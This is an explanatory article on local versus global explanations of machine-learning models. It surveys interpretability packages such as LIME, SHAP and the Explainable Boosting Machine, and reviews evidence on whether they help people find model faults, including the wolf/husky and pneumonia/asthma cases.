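# Global and local explanations of AI models: the tools offered to researchers, and whether they help find faults

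## What global and local explanations are, and which tools produce them

Explanation methods for AI describe, in terms a person can understand, how a model arrives at its outputs. The field that develops them, called explainable AI or interpretability, makes a basic distinction between local and global explanations. A local explanation describes why a model gave one particular output, and is valid for that input or ones close to it. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all the inputs people use it on.

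*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) illustrates the difference between local and global explanations with a loan model that uses an applicant's age, income and debt-to-income ratio. The model rejects one applicant who has little debt but an income below its threshold. Income alone is a good local explanation, since almost anyone with the same income would be rejected, whatever their age. Across all applicants, income alone may be a poor explanation, because the decision can depend on income and debt together. A global explanation then has to include both.

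Many of these methods come as free software packages. Researchers who build or study AI models but do not do interpretability research can install most of them in a few minutes. Whether the packages help these researchers find a model's faults is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on the kind of explanation a package produces.

### The parts of a model

A model is a function that calculates output numbers from input numbers. Training adjusts the constants in the calculation, called weights or parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. An input feature is one piece of the input, such as a column of a table, a pixel or a word. Language models take text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and first convert each token into a list of numbers.

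A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. Unlike the network's weights, activations change with every input, so a tool that reads them shows how the network processed a particular input.

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one number changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. If an extra £1,000 of income raises an applicant's approval score in a loan model by 0.02, the gradient of the score with respect to income is 0.02 per £1,000 for that applicant. It may be quite different for another applicant. Fine-tuning means training a trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers use it to change a model's behaviour, and experimenters can use it to put a defect into a model on purpose.

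### An exact definition

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give a definition that covers both scopes. Let f be the model, and let T be a candidate from some family of simple models, such as short lists of rules or linear formulas. Let A be a region of possible inputs. One quantity, L(T, f, A), measures how badly T imitates f on that region, and another, Ω(T), measures how complicated T is, for instance by counting its rules. T is an explanation of f on A if it meets two conditions:

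- L(T, f, A) is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest error that any member of the family achieves on A;
- Ω(T) is at most κ, a ceiling on complexity.

The explanation is local if A contains only the inputs within a distance r of one chosen input, and global if A is the whole region where people use f. Fossemò and colleagues trained neural networks on the recipe preferences of 54 people, using 210 labelled pairs of recipes per person, and then fitted logical rules to imitate the networks over both kinds of region. In such a case, T is a surrogate model, which is a simple model that people can read in place of the complex one it imitates.

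Under this definition, whoever asks for a local explanation has to choose r, and that choice can completely change the explanation. The error only has to be close to the lowest possible within the family, so a bad imitation of f still qualifies if no member of the family imitates f well.

### One function, two correct answers

A function of two variables can show both problems. Let f(x1, x2) equal x1 when x2 is positive and −x1 otherwise. Let x1 and x2 be independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so that x2 is positive half the time.

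At the input (0.5, 0.4), the output is 0.5 and the gradient with respect to x1 is +1, so a small increase in x1 raises the output by the same amount. At (0.5, −0.4), the output is −0.5 and the gradient is −1. The effect of x1 averaged over all inputs is ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0.

These numbers are all correct, but a researcher who sees only one of them will draw a wrong conclusion. Someone who examines only the first input will expect the output to rise with x1 everywhere, which is wrong for half of all inputs. Someone who sees only the average will conclude that x1 does not matter and may drop it from the data. But the size of the output always equals the size of x1, so dropping x1 would leave only a sign to predict from.

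The linear formula that best fits f over the whole region is the constant zero. Its mean squared error is 1/3, which equals the variance of f, so it accounts for none of the variation. It still counts as a global explanation under the definition above if the family of simple models contains only linear formulas. If the family also allows formulas with a single "if", it contains a perfect global explanation: x1, with its sign flipped when x2 is not positive. The fault was in the choice of family, and a reader could have spotted it from the explanation's faithfulness score, which measures how well the explanation matches what the model does. Readers have reason to doubt an explanation reported without that score.

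The radius matters just as much. The input (0.5, 0.05) is close to the border where the sign flips. If distance is measured by the larger of the two coordinate differences, each neighbourhood is a square. With r = 0.04, the square stays on the positive side, and the best linear fit gives x1 a slope of 1 and x2 a slope of 0. With r = 0.5, only 55% of the square is on the positive side, so the slope for x1 falls to 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, while the slope for x2 rises to about 1.5. The radius, which many users leave at its default, therefore determines whether the tool reports x1 as the only feature that matters or x2 as the main one.

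Local explanations are useful because complicated functions are often simple over a small range of inputs. Christoph Molnar's *Scope of Interpretability* gives the example of a flat of 100 square metres. Price may not rise in a straight line with size across a whole city, but it may come close between 90 and 110 square metres, and a simple explanation of that range can be more accurate than any simple explanation of the whole market. Molnar is pessimistic about understanding a whole model at once. Even a linear model with five features is more than a person can picture, and in practice people who try to understand a whole model look at parts of it, such as single weights.

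### Cases that fall between the two

Many of the packages' outputs describe neither one input nor the whole model. The definition helps to sort them by the region each explanation covers.

A common global explanation is an average of many local scores. For every row of a dataset, a tool computes feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to the output, and then averages them. The result is global because it describes the whole dataset, but averaging discards information. In the two-variable function, the plain average for x1 is 0. The average of the absolute values is 1, which correctly marks x1 as important but doesn't show that the direction of its effect flips. Neither average can be used to predict an output, as a surrogate model can, and a chart of such averages can look identical for two models that behave quite differently.

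Explanations of a group of inputs also fall between local and global. According to *Scope of Interpretability*, a researcher can either apply a global method to the group as if it were the complete dataset, or explain each member separately and pool the results. For the group of inputs with x2 above zero, both methods give the right answer, +1. A group can also be defined by leaving part of the input unspecified. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a small model that labels a cup of water liquid if the room temperature plus the warmth added by a heater lies between 0 and 100 degrees. If someone knows only that the room is at −10 degrees, the useful explanation is that the label is "liquid" if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. This explanation covers infinitely many inputs, but far from all of them. Groups deserve more attention than a simple local/global split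 gives them, because many real faults affect a group, such as patients scanned at one hospital.

The hardest case to classify as global or local is the learned feature, a pattern inside a network that responds to a recognisable concept. If a pattern becomes active on legal language, the label "legal language" is global because it applies to every text the network might process, although it describes only one part of the network and not the network's outputs. A measurement of how strongly the pattern responds to the fourth token of one prompt is local. A label that fits most texts can still be wrong for that token. Neither the label nor the measurement shows how the pattern affects the final answer, so a researcher has to test that separately, for example by switching the pattern off and observing the output.

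### Global explanations can be easier to compute

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, for one well-studied family of explanations, describing a whole model takes less computing time than describing one output.

These explanations are sets of input features. A set S is a sufficient reason for a prediction if holding the features in S at their present values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. This strict definition often makes S too large to be useful, so Bassan and colleagues work mostly with a softer one. It uses the probability that the model gives the same label to an input and to a second input drawn at random from those that match the first on S. A local explanation requires this probability to reach a threshold δ for one given input, while a global explanation requires its average over all inputs to reach δ.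 A good explanation is also minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of S would meet the same requirement.

For decision trees with independent features, Bassan and colleagues show that an algorithm can find a minimal global set in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a minimal local set for the same trees is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The same difference holds for neural networks and large collections of trees when a fixed, finite dataset replaces the full range of inputs. The gap is wider for the smallest possible set. With such a dataset and independent features, a simple algorithm finds a global set whose size is within a bounded factor of the optimum. In the local case, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor,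 even when the dataset has a single row.

A toy example shows why. A lender approves anyone with a high income or low debt, and each is true of half the applicants, independently. One approved applicant has a low income and low debt. If S is empty, a random second applicant gets the same result with probability 3/4. If S contains income, the second applicant must also have a low income, and the probability drops to 1/2 because only those with low debt are now approved. If S contains debt as well, the probability rises to 1. Adding a feature can therefore make an explanation worse. As a result, the obvious search, which starts with all the features and deletes them one at a time, can get stuck at a set from which no single feature can be deleted, even though deleting several together would have worked.

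Averaged over all four kinds of applicant, the same three sets score 5/8, 3/4 and 1. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global average never falls when S grows. So if no single feature can be deleted, no larger group can be either, and deleting features one at a time must end at a minimal set.

Koriche and Bounia object that a global explanation fitted to a finite dataset may miss the model's actual logic, because with many features the dataset covers a negligible fraction of the possible inputs. Their own algorithm queries the model on inputs outside any dataset. With high probability, it returns a set of at most k features that scores within a chosen margin of the best possible score. The running time increases steeply with k, but they argue for small sets anyway because people can keep track of only about four or five interacting variables. On neural networks, the algorithm found the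 best set more often than a method modelled on that of Bassan and colleagues, especially for larger k. However, the algorithm assumes that the input features are independent of one another, which is almost certainly untrue of income and debt in a table of loan applicants.

Whatever algorithm computes it, a global explanation can also hide differences between individuals. In the toy lender, income alone scores 3/4 globally, the average of 1 for applicants with high incomes and 1/2 for those with low incomes. For the low-income group, knowing the income is no better than tossing a coin. A global explanation that is easy to compute therefore does not replace the harder local one for a person who was refused. The result also does not apply to the speed of popular packages such as LIME and SHAP, which output scores for features rather than minimal sets with guarantees.

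### Readability and access are separate matters

Scope is often confused with two other distinctions. One is between post hoc explanations, which are computed after training for a model that was not built to be readable, and models that are readable by design, such as a short decision tree. The whole tree is a global explanation, and the path from the top of the tree to a single answer is a local one. State and colleagues point out that a tree can also be used post hoc, as a surrogate for an unreadable model, either over the full range of inputs or around one of them. They add that a large tree is not easy to understand, so readability by design is a matter of degree.

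The other distinction is what access a tool needs to the model. A black-box tool uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box tool reads or changes its internals, such as gradients or activations. Seldon's *Introduction*, part of the documentation for the Alibi package, notes that most writing on machine learning uses "black box" differently, to mean a model too complicated for people to follow, whatever access they have to it. According to Seldon, white-box tools are typically faster because they can use the internals.

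The three distinctions are independent of each other. Alibi includes Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP, which both produce local feature attributions, but Kernel SHAP is a black-box method and Tree SHAP is a white-box method for models made of decision trees. Permutation importance, also in Alibi, is global and black-box, and integrated gradients is local and white-box.

For language models, access to the internals can affect how faithful an explanation is, as well as how quickly it can be produced. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to score the tokens of a prompt. Some methods alter or remove tokens and observe the output, which requires no knowledge of the internals. These methods can require a lot of computation, and they feed the model unnatural text, which can make the explanation unfaithful. Other methods use gradients, which avoids the unnatural text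 but requires access to the internals. A researcher who can reach a commercial model only through a paid interface therefore has to use black-box tools, despite their weaknesses.

### The packages on offer

Eight packages are often recommended to researchers. How well they are maintained varies more than you would expect from their popularity, and an unmaintained package tends to break as the libraries it depends on change.

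The Python version of LIME needs only a function that takes in text or an array of numbers and returns a probability for each class, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. But the last release listed in piwheels' *lime* is dated 26 June 2020, and PyPI, the main index of Python packages, still offers that version. The separate version for the R language has a newer release, which R Observatory dates to 16 October 2026.

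SHAP is under active development, and its *Release notes* list many fixes in version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026. Some were for bugs that could make the explanations themselves wrong. For example, the GPU version of the tree method had been sending missing values down a different branch from the one the original model used.

InterpretML released version 0.7.8 on 17 March 2026, according to piwheels' *interpret-core*. Its best-known component is the Explainable Boosting Machine, a model from Microsoft Research that is designed to be readable. In CRAN's *Fit Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2026), the package's own developers describe the model as being as accurate as leading tree-based methods.

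Captum works on models built in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* lists model developers first among its intended users, followed by interpretability researchers. Captum's developers have retired its visual interface, Captum Insights, so it is now only a library for people who write code. Anaconda also distributes the package, and its *captum* page shows an update on 17 April 2026.

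The other four are Alibi, from the company Seldon; the Learning Interpretability Tool, a visual interface from Google; Neuronpedia, a website for browsing learned features in openly available language models; and circuit-tracer, which maps the steps inside a language model that lead to one answer.

| Package | Scope | Access it needs | Maintained in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Local | Black-box | Python: no release since June 2020; R: yes |
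| SHAP | Local scores, which its charts pool into global summaries | Black-box for any model; white-box for faster versions | Yes, release in May |
| InterpretML | Global and local | Trains its own readable model; also includes black-box tools | Yes, release in March |
| Captum | Mostly local | Mostly white-box, PyTorch models | Probably, package update in April |
| Alibi | Global or local, by method | Black-box or white-box, by method | Unconfirmed |
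| Learning Interpretability Tool | Local scores beside views of a whole dataset | Outputs; internals for some views | Unconfirmed |
| Neuronpedia | Global labels for learned features, with readings on single tokens | White-box, for models the site covers | Unconfirmed |
| circuit-tracer | Local, one prompt at a time | White-box | Unconfirmed |

Anyone planning to rely on one of the packages marked "unconfirmed" should look at the date of the latest change to its code first.

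### What would show that a tool helps

A well-maintained package can still be useless for finding faults. Seldon gives two reasons why the usual first impression, that an explanation looks sensible, is weak evidence. Engineers tend to expect an image classifier to use the same parts of a picture that a person would, so they may reject a working model that uses other parts. The opposite mistake, approving a faulty model, is worse. Seldon quotes a description of risk analysts who review explanations before a model's launch to check that it relies on the features a human would use. If the analysts share a bias that is in the data, they will approve the biased model.

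Studies give better evidence when the experimenters already know what the fault is, usually because they created it. For example, they might add a small hospital tag to most of the X-rays that show pneumonia, train a classifier on the X-rays, and confirm that it now responds to the tag. The tag is a spurious cue, which means something in the data that predicts the label but has no real connection with it. A defect that experimenters introduce in this way is called a planted fault, and it allows them to mark a participant's diagnosis right or wrong. Planted faults may be cruder than the ones that arise by accident, so a tool's success with them is closer to a minimum requirement than to proof that it works. A careful study also includes some models with no fault, because a tool that makes people see problems everywhere will score well if every model has one.

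The study also needs a comparison group that works on the same models for the same time without the tool. The tool should be judged by its uplift, the improvement in performance over working without it. Suppose 18 of 30 researchers find the tag with the tool, and 16 of another 30 find it by scrolling through the classifier's mistakes. The uplift is then about 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 13, so the experiment cannot distinguish the tool from no tool. Many published demonstrations have no comparison group, so their success rates are hard to interpret.

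Finally, the participants must not know what to look for. Someone who has heard that the model may be using hospital tags will check whether the explanation highlights the corner of the X-ray where the tag sits. Confirming a suspicion this way has some value, but in real work people usually don't have one to confirm. Without it, a heat map that highlights that corner may mean nothing to them.

Some useful tests of explanations don't require the model to have a fault. Counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model does when the input is changed. The tester shows a person an input, the model's output and the explanation, then alters the input and asks for the new output. Other people make the same predictions without the explanation, and the score is the difference in accuracy. For the two-variable function at (0.5, 0.4), a person given the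 local explanation "x1 has an effect of +1" will correctly predict 0.8 when x1 rises to 0.8. But if x2 changes to −0.4 instead, they will expect the output to stay at 0.5, when it will be −0.5. A person given the rule with the "if" in it will predict both outputs correctly.

As the example shows, the score depends on which changes the tester picks. Small changes to x1 would have made the local explanation look perfect. This is the method's main weakness for finding faults. If none of the altered X-rays adds or removes a hospital tag, a person can predict every answer correctly and never learn that the tag matters. The method's attraction is that the right answers are the model's own outputs, so testers can apply it to behaviour that nobody planted, as in the CHIVE test.

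## LIME: explaining one prediction with a simple model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a model's output for one input by fitting a simple surrogate model around that input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it for text and images, and the software package also handles tables. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) describes LIME and SHAP as two of the most popular tools for explaining black-box models.

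### How it works

LIME goes through four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the input. For text it deletes random words, and for images it greys out random superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For tables it draws new values for each column.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher for copies closer to the original.
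4. It fits a linear formula with only a few features to the weighted outputs.

The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. For text and images, the formula's only inputs are ones and zeros that record which pieces each copy kept. The explanation can therefore be about words even if the model works with lists of numbers that no person could read.

Let f be the model, g a candidate formula, z an altered copy, z′ its list of ones and zeros, and π(z) its weight. LIME looks for the g that minimises

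L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

The penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the copy to the original. The constant σ, called the kernel width, determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Fossemò and colleagues took their definition of an explanation from LIME, but their local version uses a sharp cutoff at radius r instead of a gradual fall in weight.

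LIME chooses the K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, because checking every set of K features would take too long. It then calculates the coefficients of the chosen features by ordinary least squares. On a 2016 laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain an output of a 1,000-tree model in under three seconds. Explaining an output of a large image network took about ten minutes.

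### A three-word example

Suppose a classifier gives the review "Nobody was bored" a 0.9 probability of being positive. It treats "bored" as negative unless "Nobody" is also present, and it ignores "was".

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the text version of LIME does by default. It picks a random number of words to delete, from one up to all of them, and then picks which ones. If t is the fraction of words deleted, the weight is exp(−8 × (1 − √(1 − t))²). Three words allow seven altered copies:

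| Altered copy | Words deleted | Weight | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody bored | 1 | 0.76 | 0.9 |
| was bored | 1 | 0.76 | 0.1 |
| Nobody was | 1 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Nobody | 2 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| was | 2 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| bored | 2 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| (empty) | 3 | 0.0003 | 0.5 |

With a large sample of these copies, the best linear fit has an intercept of about 0.23 and coefficients of about 0.47 for "Nobody", −0.14 for "was" and 0.07 for "bored". If the user sets K to 1, only "Nobody" remains, with a coefficient of 0.50.

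The explanation correctly ranks "Nobody" first, but it gives "was" a larger coefficient than "bored", even though the classifier ignores "was". A linear formula has no term for two words acting together, so the fit spreads the error over all three words. The formula also gives the full sentence a probability of 0.63, while the classifier gives it 0.9. A user who checked the explanation's faithfulness would see the problem, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting an estimate of faithfulness.

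LIME does better on simpler models. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, for small decision trees, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that decide the output. For linear text models, a word's coefficient is approximately the model's weight for the word multiplied by the number that represents the word in that document.

### Choosing a few explanations to represent the model

A single explanation reveals little about the whole model, and few people would read hundreds. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME (for "submodular pick"), which selects a small, varied set of inputs for the user to look at. It first runs LIME on every input in a dataset. For text, it calculates a word's importance as the square root of the sum of the word's absolute coefficients across all the explanations. The score for a set of inputs is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of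 their explanations, so repeating a word does not raise the score.

For example, suppose "Posting" has a coefficient of 1 in nine explanations, "God" in four and "Host" in one. Their importances are 3, 2 and 1. Once the user has an explanation containing "Posting" and "God", another with the same two words adds nothing, while one containing "Host" adds 1. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so SP-LIME builds a set by repeatedly adding the input that raises the score most. The resulting set always scores at least 63% of the best possible score.

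The user still gets only a few local explanations and has to generalise from them. A fault that affects few inputs usually has low importance, so SP-LIME may leave it out. Ribeiro and colleagues also had no way to select explanations for images, because a superpixel in one photo has no obvious counterpart in another.

### Non-experts repair a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested people on a fault that nobody had planted. They trained a classifier to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of online discussions. Some words in the message headers reveal which group a post came from. For example, "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism group. The classifier scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on a new set of web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would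 score 50%. Training without many of the misleading words lowered the score on the posts to 88.6% but raised it on the web pages to 69.0%.

Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw explanations of both classifiers and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. They chose well with every kind of explanation tested, and best with LIME explanations that SP-LIME had selected. However, every group saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show how much explanations helped compared with just reading the posts.

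Other workers then tried to improve the worse classifier. Each saw explanations of ten posts, with ten words in each explanation, and marked words that the classifier should not use. The first ten workers produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new workers cleaned up each of those, and a third round brought the total to 250. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers did not know that these pages existed. It improved more when SP-LIME chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. The three rounds took about 11 minutes of work per classifier.

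This is the best evidence in the paper that LIME helps non-specialists. The fault was real, and the researchers measured success by accuracy on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many mistakes on the same dataset without noticing its problems. But the researchers told the workers to look for words to remove, and "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion. A plain list of the words most typical of each group might have worked as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

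### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues planted a fault in an image classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

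The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photos with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same photos. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

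| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the task was easy. Snow is easy to see and has an everyday name, and the experimenters had picked photos in which both mistakes pointed to it. Almost half of the students named it without an explanation. Every student also answered first without the explanations and then with them, so some of the gain may have come from a second look at the photos. The test didn't include a reliable classifier, so we don't know whether the explanations would have made students distrust one of those too.

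Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the scenario with better controls. They divided 242 people into groups, including one that saw no explanations and one that saw sham heat maps unrelated to the classifier. The participants studied examples and then predicted the classifier's answers to new photos, with no explanation in view. By the last round, people without explanations predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly, and people with sham ones predicted 61.4%. People who saw the best of six real heat-map methods predicted 84.1% correctly, and three of the six methods gave a statistically significant improvement. This makes it more believable that explanations helped the original students, although LIME was not one of the six methods. Both experiments used a cue that is easy to see. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting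 Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) covers people who had no warning of the cue.

LIME has had mixed results in controlled tests of whether it helps people predict a model's outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five methods on text and tables, and LIME clearly helped only with tables. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped them.

### Different runs, different explanations

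LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Zhou and colleagues explained one prediction of a breast cancer model 100 times, with 1,000 copies per run and five features per explanation, and only three features appeared consistently.

The problem was worse for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 input features. Zhou and colleagues measured the overlap between two explanations as the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. Over 20 runs per patient, the top five features overlapped by an average of only 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. A researcher who ran LIME once could not have seen this. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that fixing the random seed makes the results repeat, but that only preserves one arbitrary sample.

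One remedy is to use more copies. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values if the sample is large enough, but their proof requires an impractical number of copies for long texts or narrow kernels. S-LIME, the tool Zhou and colleagues built, sets the number of copies as it runs. When two features are candidates for the next place in the explanation, it tests whether they would keep the same order in a new sample, and draws more copies if they might not. For the two sepsis patients, this raised the top-five overlap to 1.0 and 0.78.

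Even a stable explanation may be only one of several that fit about equally well. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) applied LIME's fitting procedure to a model of census data, using resampled real records near each of 250 people. Drawing a fresh sample changed the top feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling every column separately changed it in 20%, but the error on nearby real people barely changed. Researchers therefore can't always determine which feature to believe by measuring faithfulness.

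### Kernel width

The kernel width can change an explanation as much as the sample does. In the three-word example, a kernel so wide that every copy has the same weight changes the coefficient of "bored" from +0.07 to −0.13. With a real classifier, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the coefficient of "came" was negative for a narrow kernel and positive at the default width. For tables, the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar knows of no good justification for that number and considers the choice of neighbourhood LIME's biggest problem. He advises trying several widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense.

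A narrow kernel keeps the explanation local but makes it less stable. *GLIME* (2023) traces much of LIME's instability on images to the small default kernel width, which leaves most copies with almost no weight. It proposes drawing copies close to the original instead. *OptiLIME* (2020) keeps LIME's sampling and searches for a width that balances stability against faithfulness.

Reporting an average faithfulness score does not solve the problem either, because the fit can be worse near the input than on average. In a separate test on artificial data, Burger explained points on a classifier's decision boundary with wide neighbourhoods. The squared error was 0.109 close to those points and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4% of the test copies were close, so the larger error there had little effect on the average. A researcher should therefore check the fit at the input itself as well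 as on average.

### Inputs the model would never see

LIME learns about a model from its outputs on altered copies of an input, and many of these copies are unlike real data. For tables, it draws each column separately and ignores the links between columns. When Burger ran an anomaly detector on census records, it flagged 35.9% of LIME's artificial records as unusual, against 10.1% of the real ones. However, only 0.2% of the artificial records broke physical limits, such as by having a negative age.

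Deleting words causes similar trouble. *LIME-LLM* (2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which can become "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond unpredictably to this. *LIME-LLM* proposes having a language model write fluent variations instead, but the explanation then also depends on which variations the language model writes. Whoever trains a classifier can also exploit these weaknesses to make the explanations misleading.

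Other researchers have replaced the linear formula. The method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) had lower error than LIME at the default kernel width, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-based surrogate. A more flexible surrogate could represent the interaction between "Nobody" and "bored", but it may be harder to read.

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveyed dozens of such variants. About half had no public code, and many of the papers compared their variant only with the original LIME. A non-specialist who wants something better than the original therefore has little evidence for choosing among them.

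## Additive models and effect plots: describing a whole model

LIME explains one output at a time. Researchers who work with tables of data can instead train a model that is simple enough to read in full. The best-known such model that still competes on accuracy is the generalised additive model, which predicts by adding up one number for each input feature. Each number comes from a curve that a person can plot, and because these curves are the model, the plots describe it exactly.

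### One curve per feature

A generalised additive model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the average outcome the model predicts, β₀ is a constant, and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. The link function g adapts the sum to the kind of outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). With this link, the model is logistic regression if every curve is a straight line.

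In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia. The average risk of about 10% corresponds to log odds of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the patient's other features contribute nothing, the total is −0.85, which is a 30% risk of death. For a patient under 50 with the same fever, age subtracts 0.27, and the risk is 19%. The list of contributions is an exact local explanation of one prediction, and the curves are a global explanation of the model.

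The Explainable Boosting Machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) introduced in *InterpretML*, is a fast implementation of the method that Caruana and colleagues used. It builds the curves gradually:

1. Every curve starts flat.
2. The algorithm fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only one feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve.
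3. It does the same for the next feature, and cycles through all of them many times. The settings that Nori and colleagues recommend for the best accuracy use 5,000 cycles and a fraction of 0.01.
4. It repeats the process on resampled data and averages the results. The spread between the repeats gives each curve its error bars.

The steps are so small that the order of the features makes no difference, so if two features are correlated, the first does not get all the credit just because of its position.

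A sum of separate curves can't represent an effect that depends on another feature, such as the sign flip in the two-variable function described earlier. The algorithm can therefore add terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which people can read as heat maps. Caruana and colleagues' method fits the single curves first, ranks all pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining errors, and keeps the best few. The model leaves out interactions among three or more features.

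Nori and colleagues compared the Explainable Boosting Machine with four other kinds of model on five datasets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The Explainable Boosting Machine was best or joint best on four of the datasets. On the fifth, credit card fraud, it scored 0.975, behind the boosted-tree package XGBoost at 0.981. Every model ran with its default settings, which may have been unfair to some. LightGBM, another boosted-tree package, scored only 0.685 on the fraud data. These results apply only to tabular data. A curve for one pixel of a photo would be useless, because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it.

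### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project called Cost-Effective HealthCare tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would deny asthma patients the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

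The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks had learned other dangerous patterns that they had no way to identify. They chose logistic regression for the trial instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change that weight by hand.

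Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with 46 curves and 10 pairwise terms on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and so did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since these patients may get earlier and more intensive care, but they wanted further investigation before changing the terms. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that the 1990s program had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Nobody noticed those patterns until they saw the additive model, so they are better evidence for the method than the asthma term, which the researchers already knew to look for.

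The heart rate curve revealed a different problem. It was featureless between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found no patients in that range. The data gave 91% of patients a heart rate of 0, which meant either nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal.

An expert can easily edit the model by deleting a term, and this doesn't bias the predictions overall because each term averages zero over the training patients. But without the asthma term, the model ignores asthma and still underestimates the risk to an asthmatic patient who may be sent home. The expert could instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The data can't show by how much, because most of the asthmatic patients received intensive treatment, so the expert has to choose the number. Caruana and colleagues reported no test of an edited model.

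Measuring accuracy on held-out patients would not have exposed the fault, because those patients had received the same kind of care. Whether it is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) describes the unedited model as correct for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The AUCs for the two tasks were:

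| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive with pairwise terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The table omits the old neural networks, but they had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same pneumonia data, which puts them roughly level with the additive model. Using the readable model therefore sacrificed little or no accuracy on either task.

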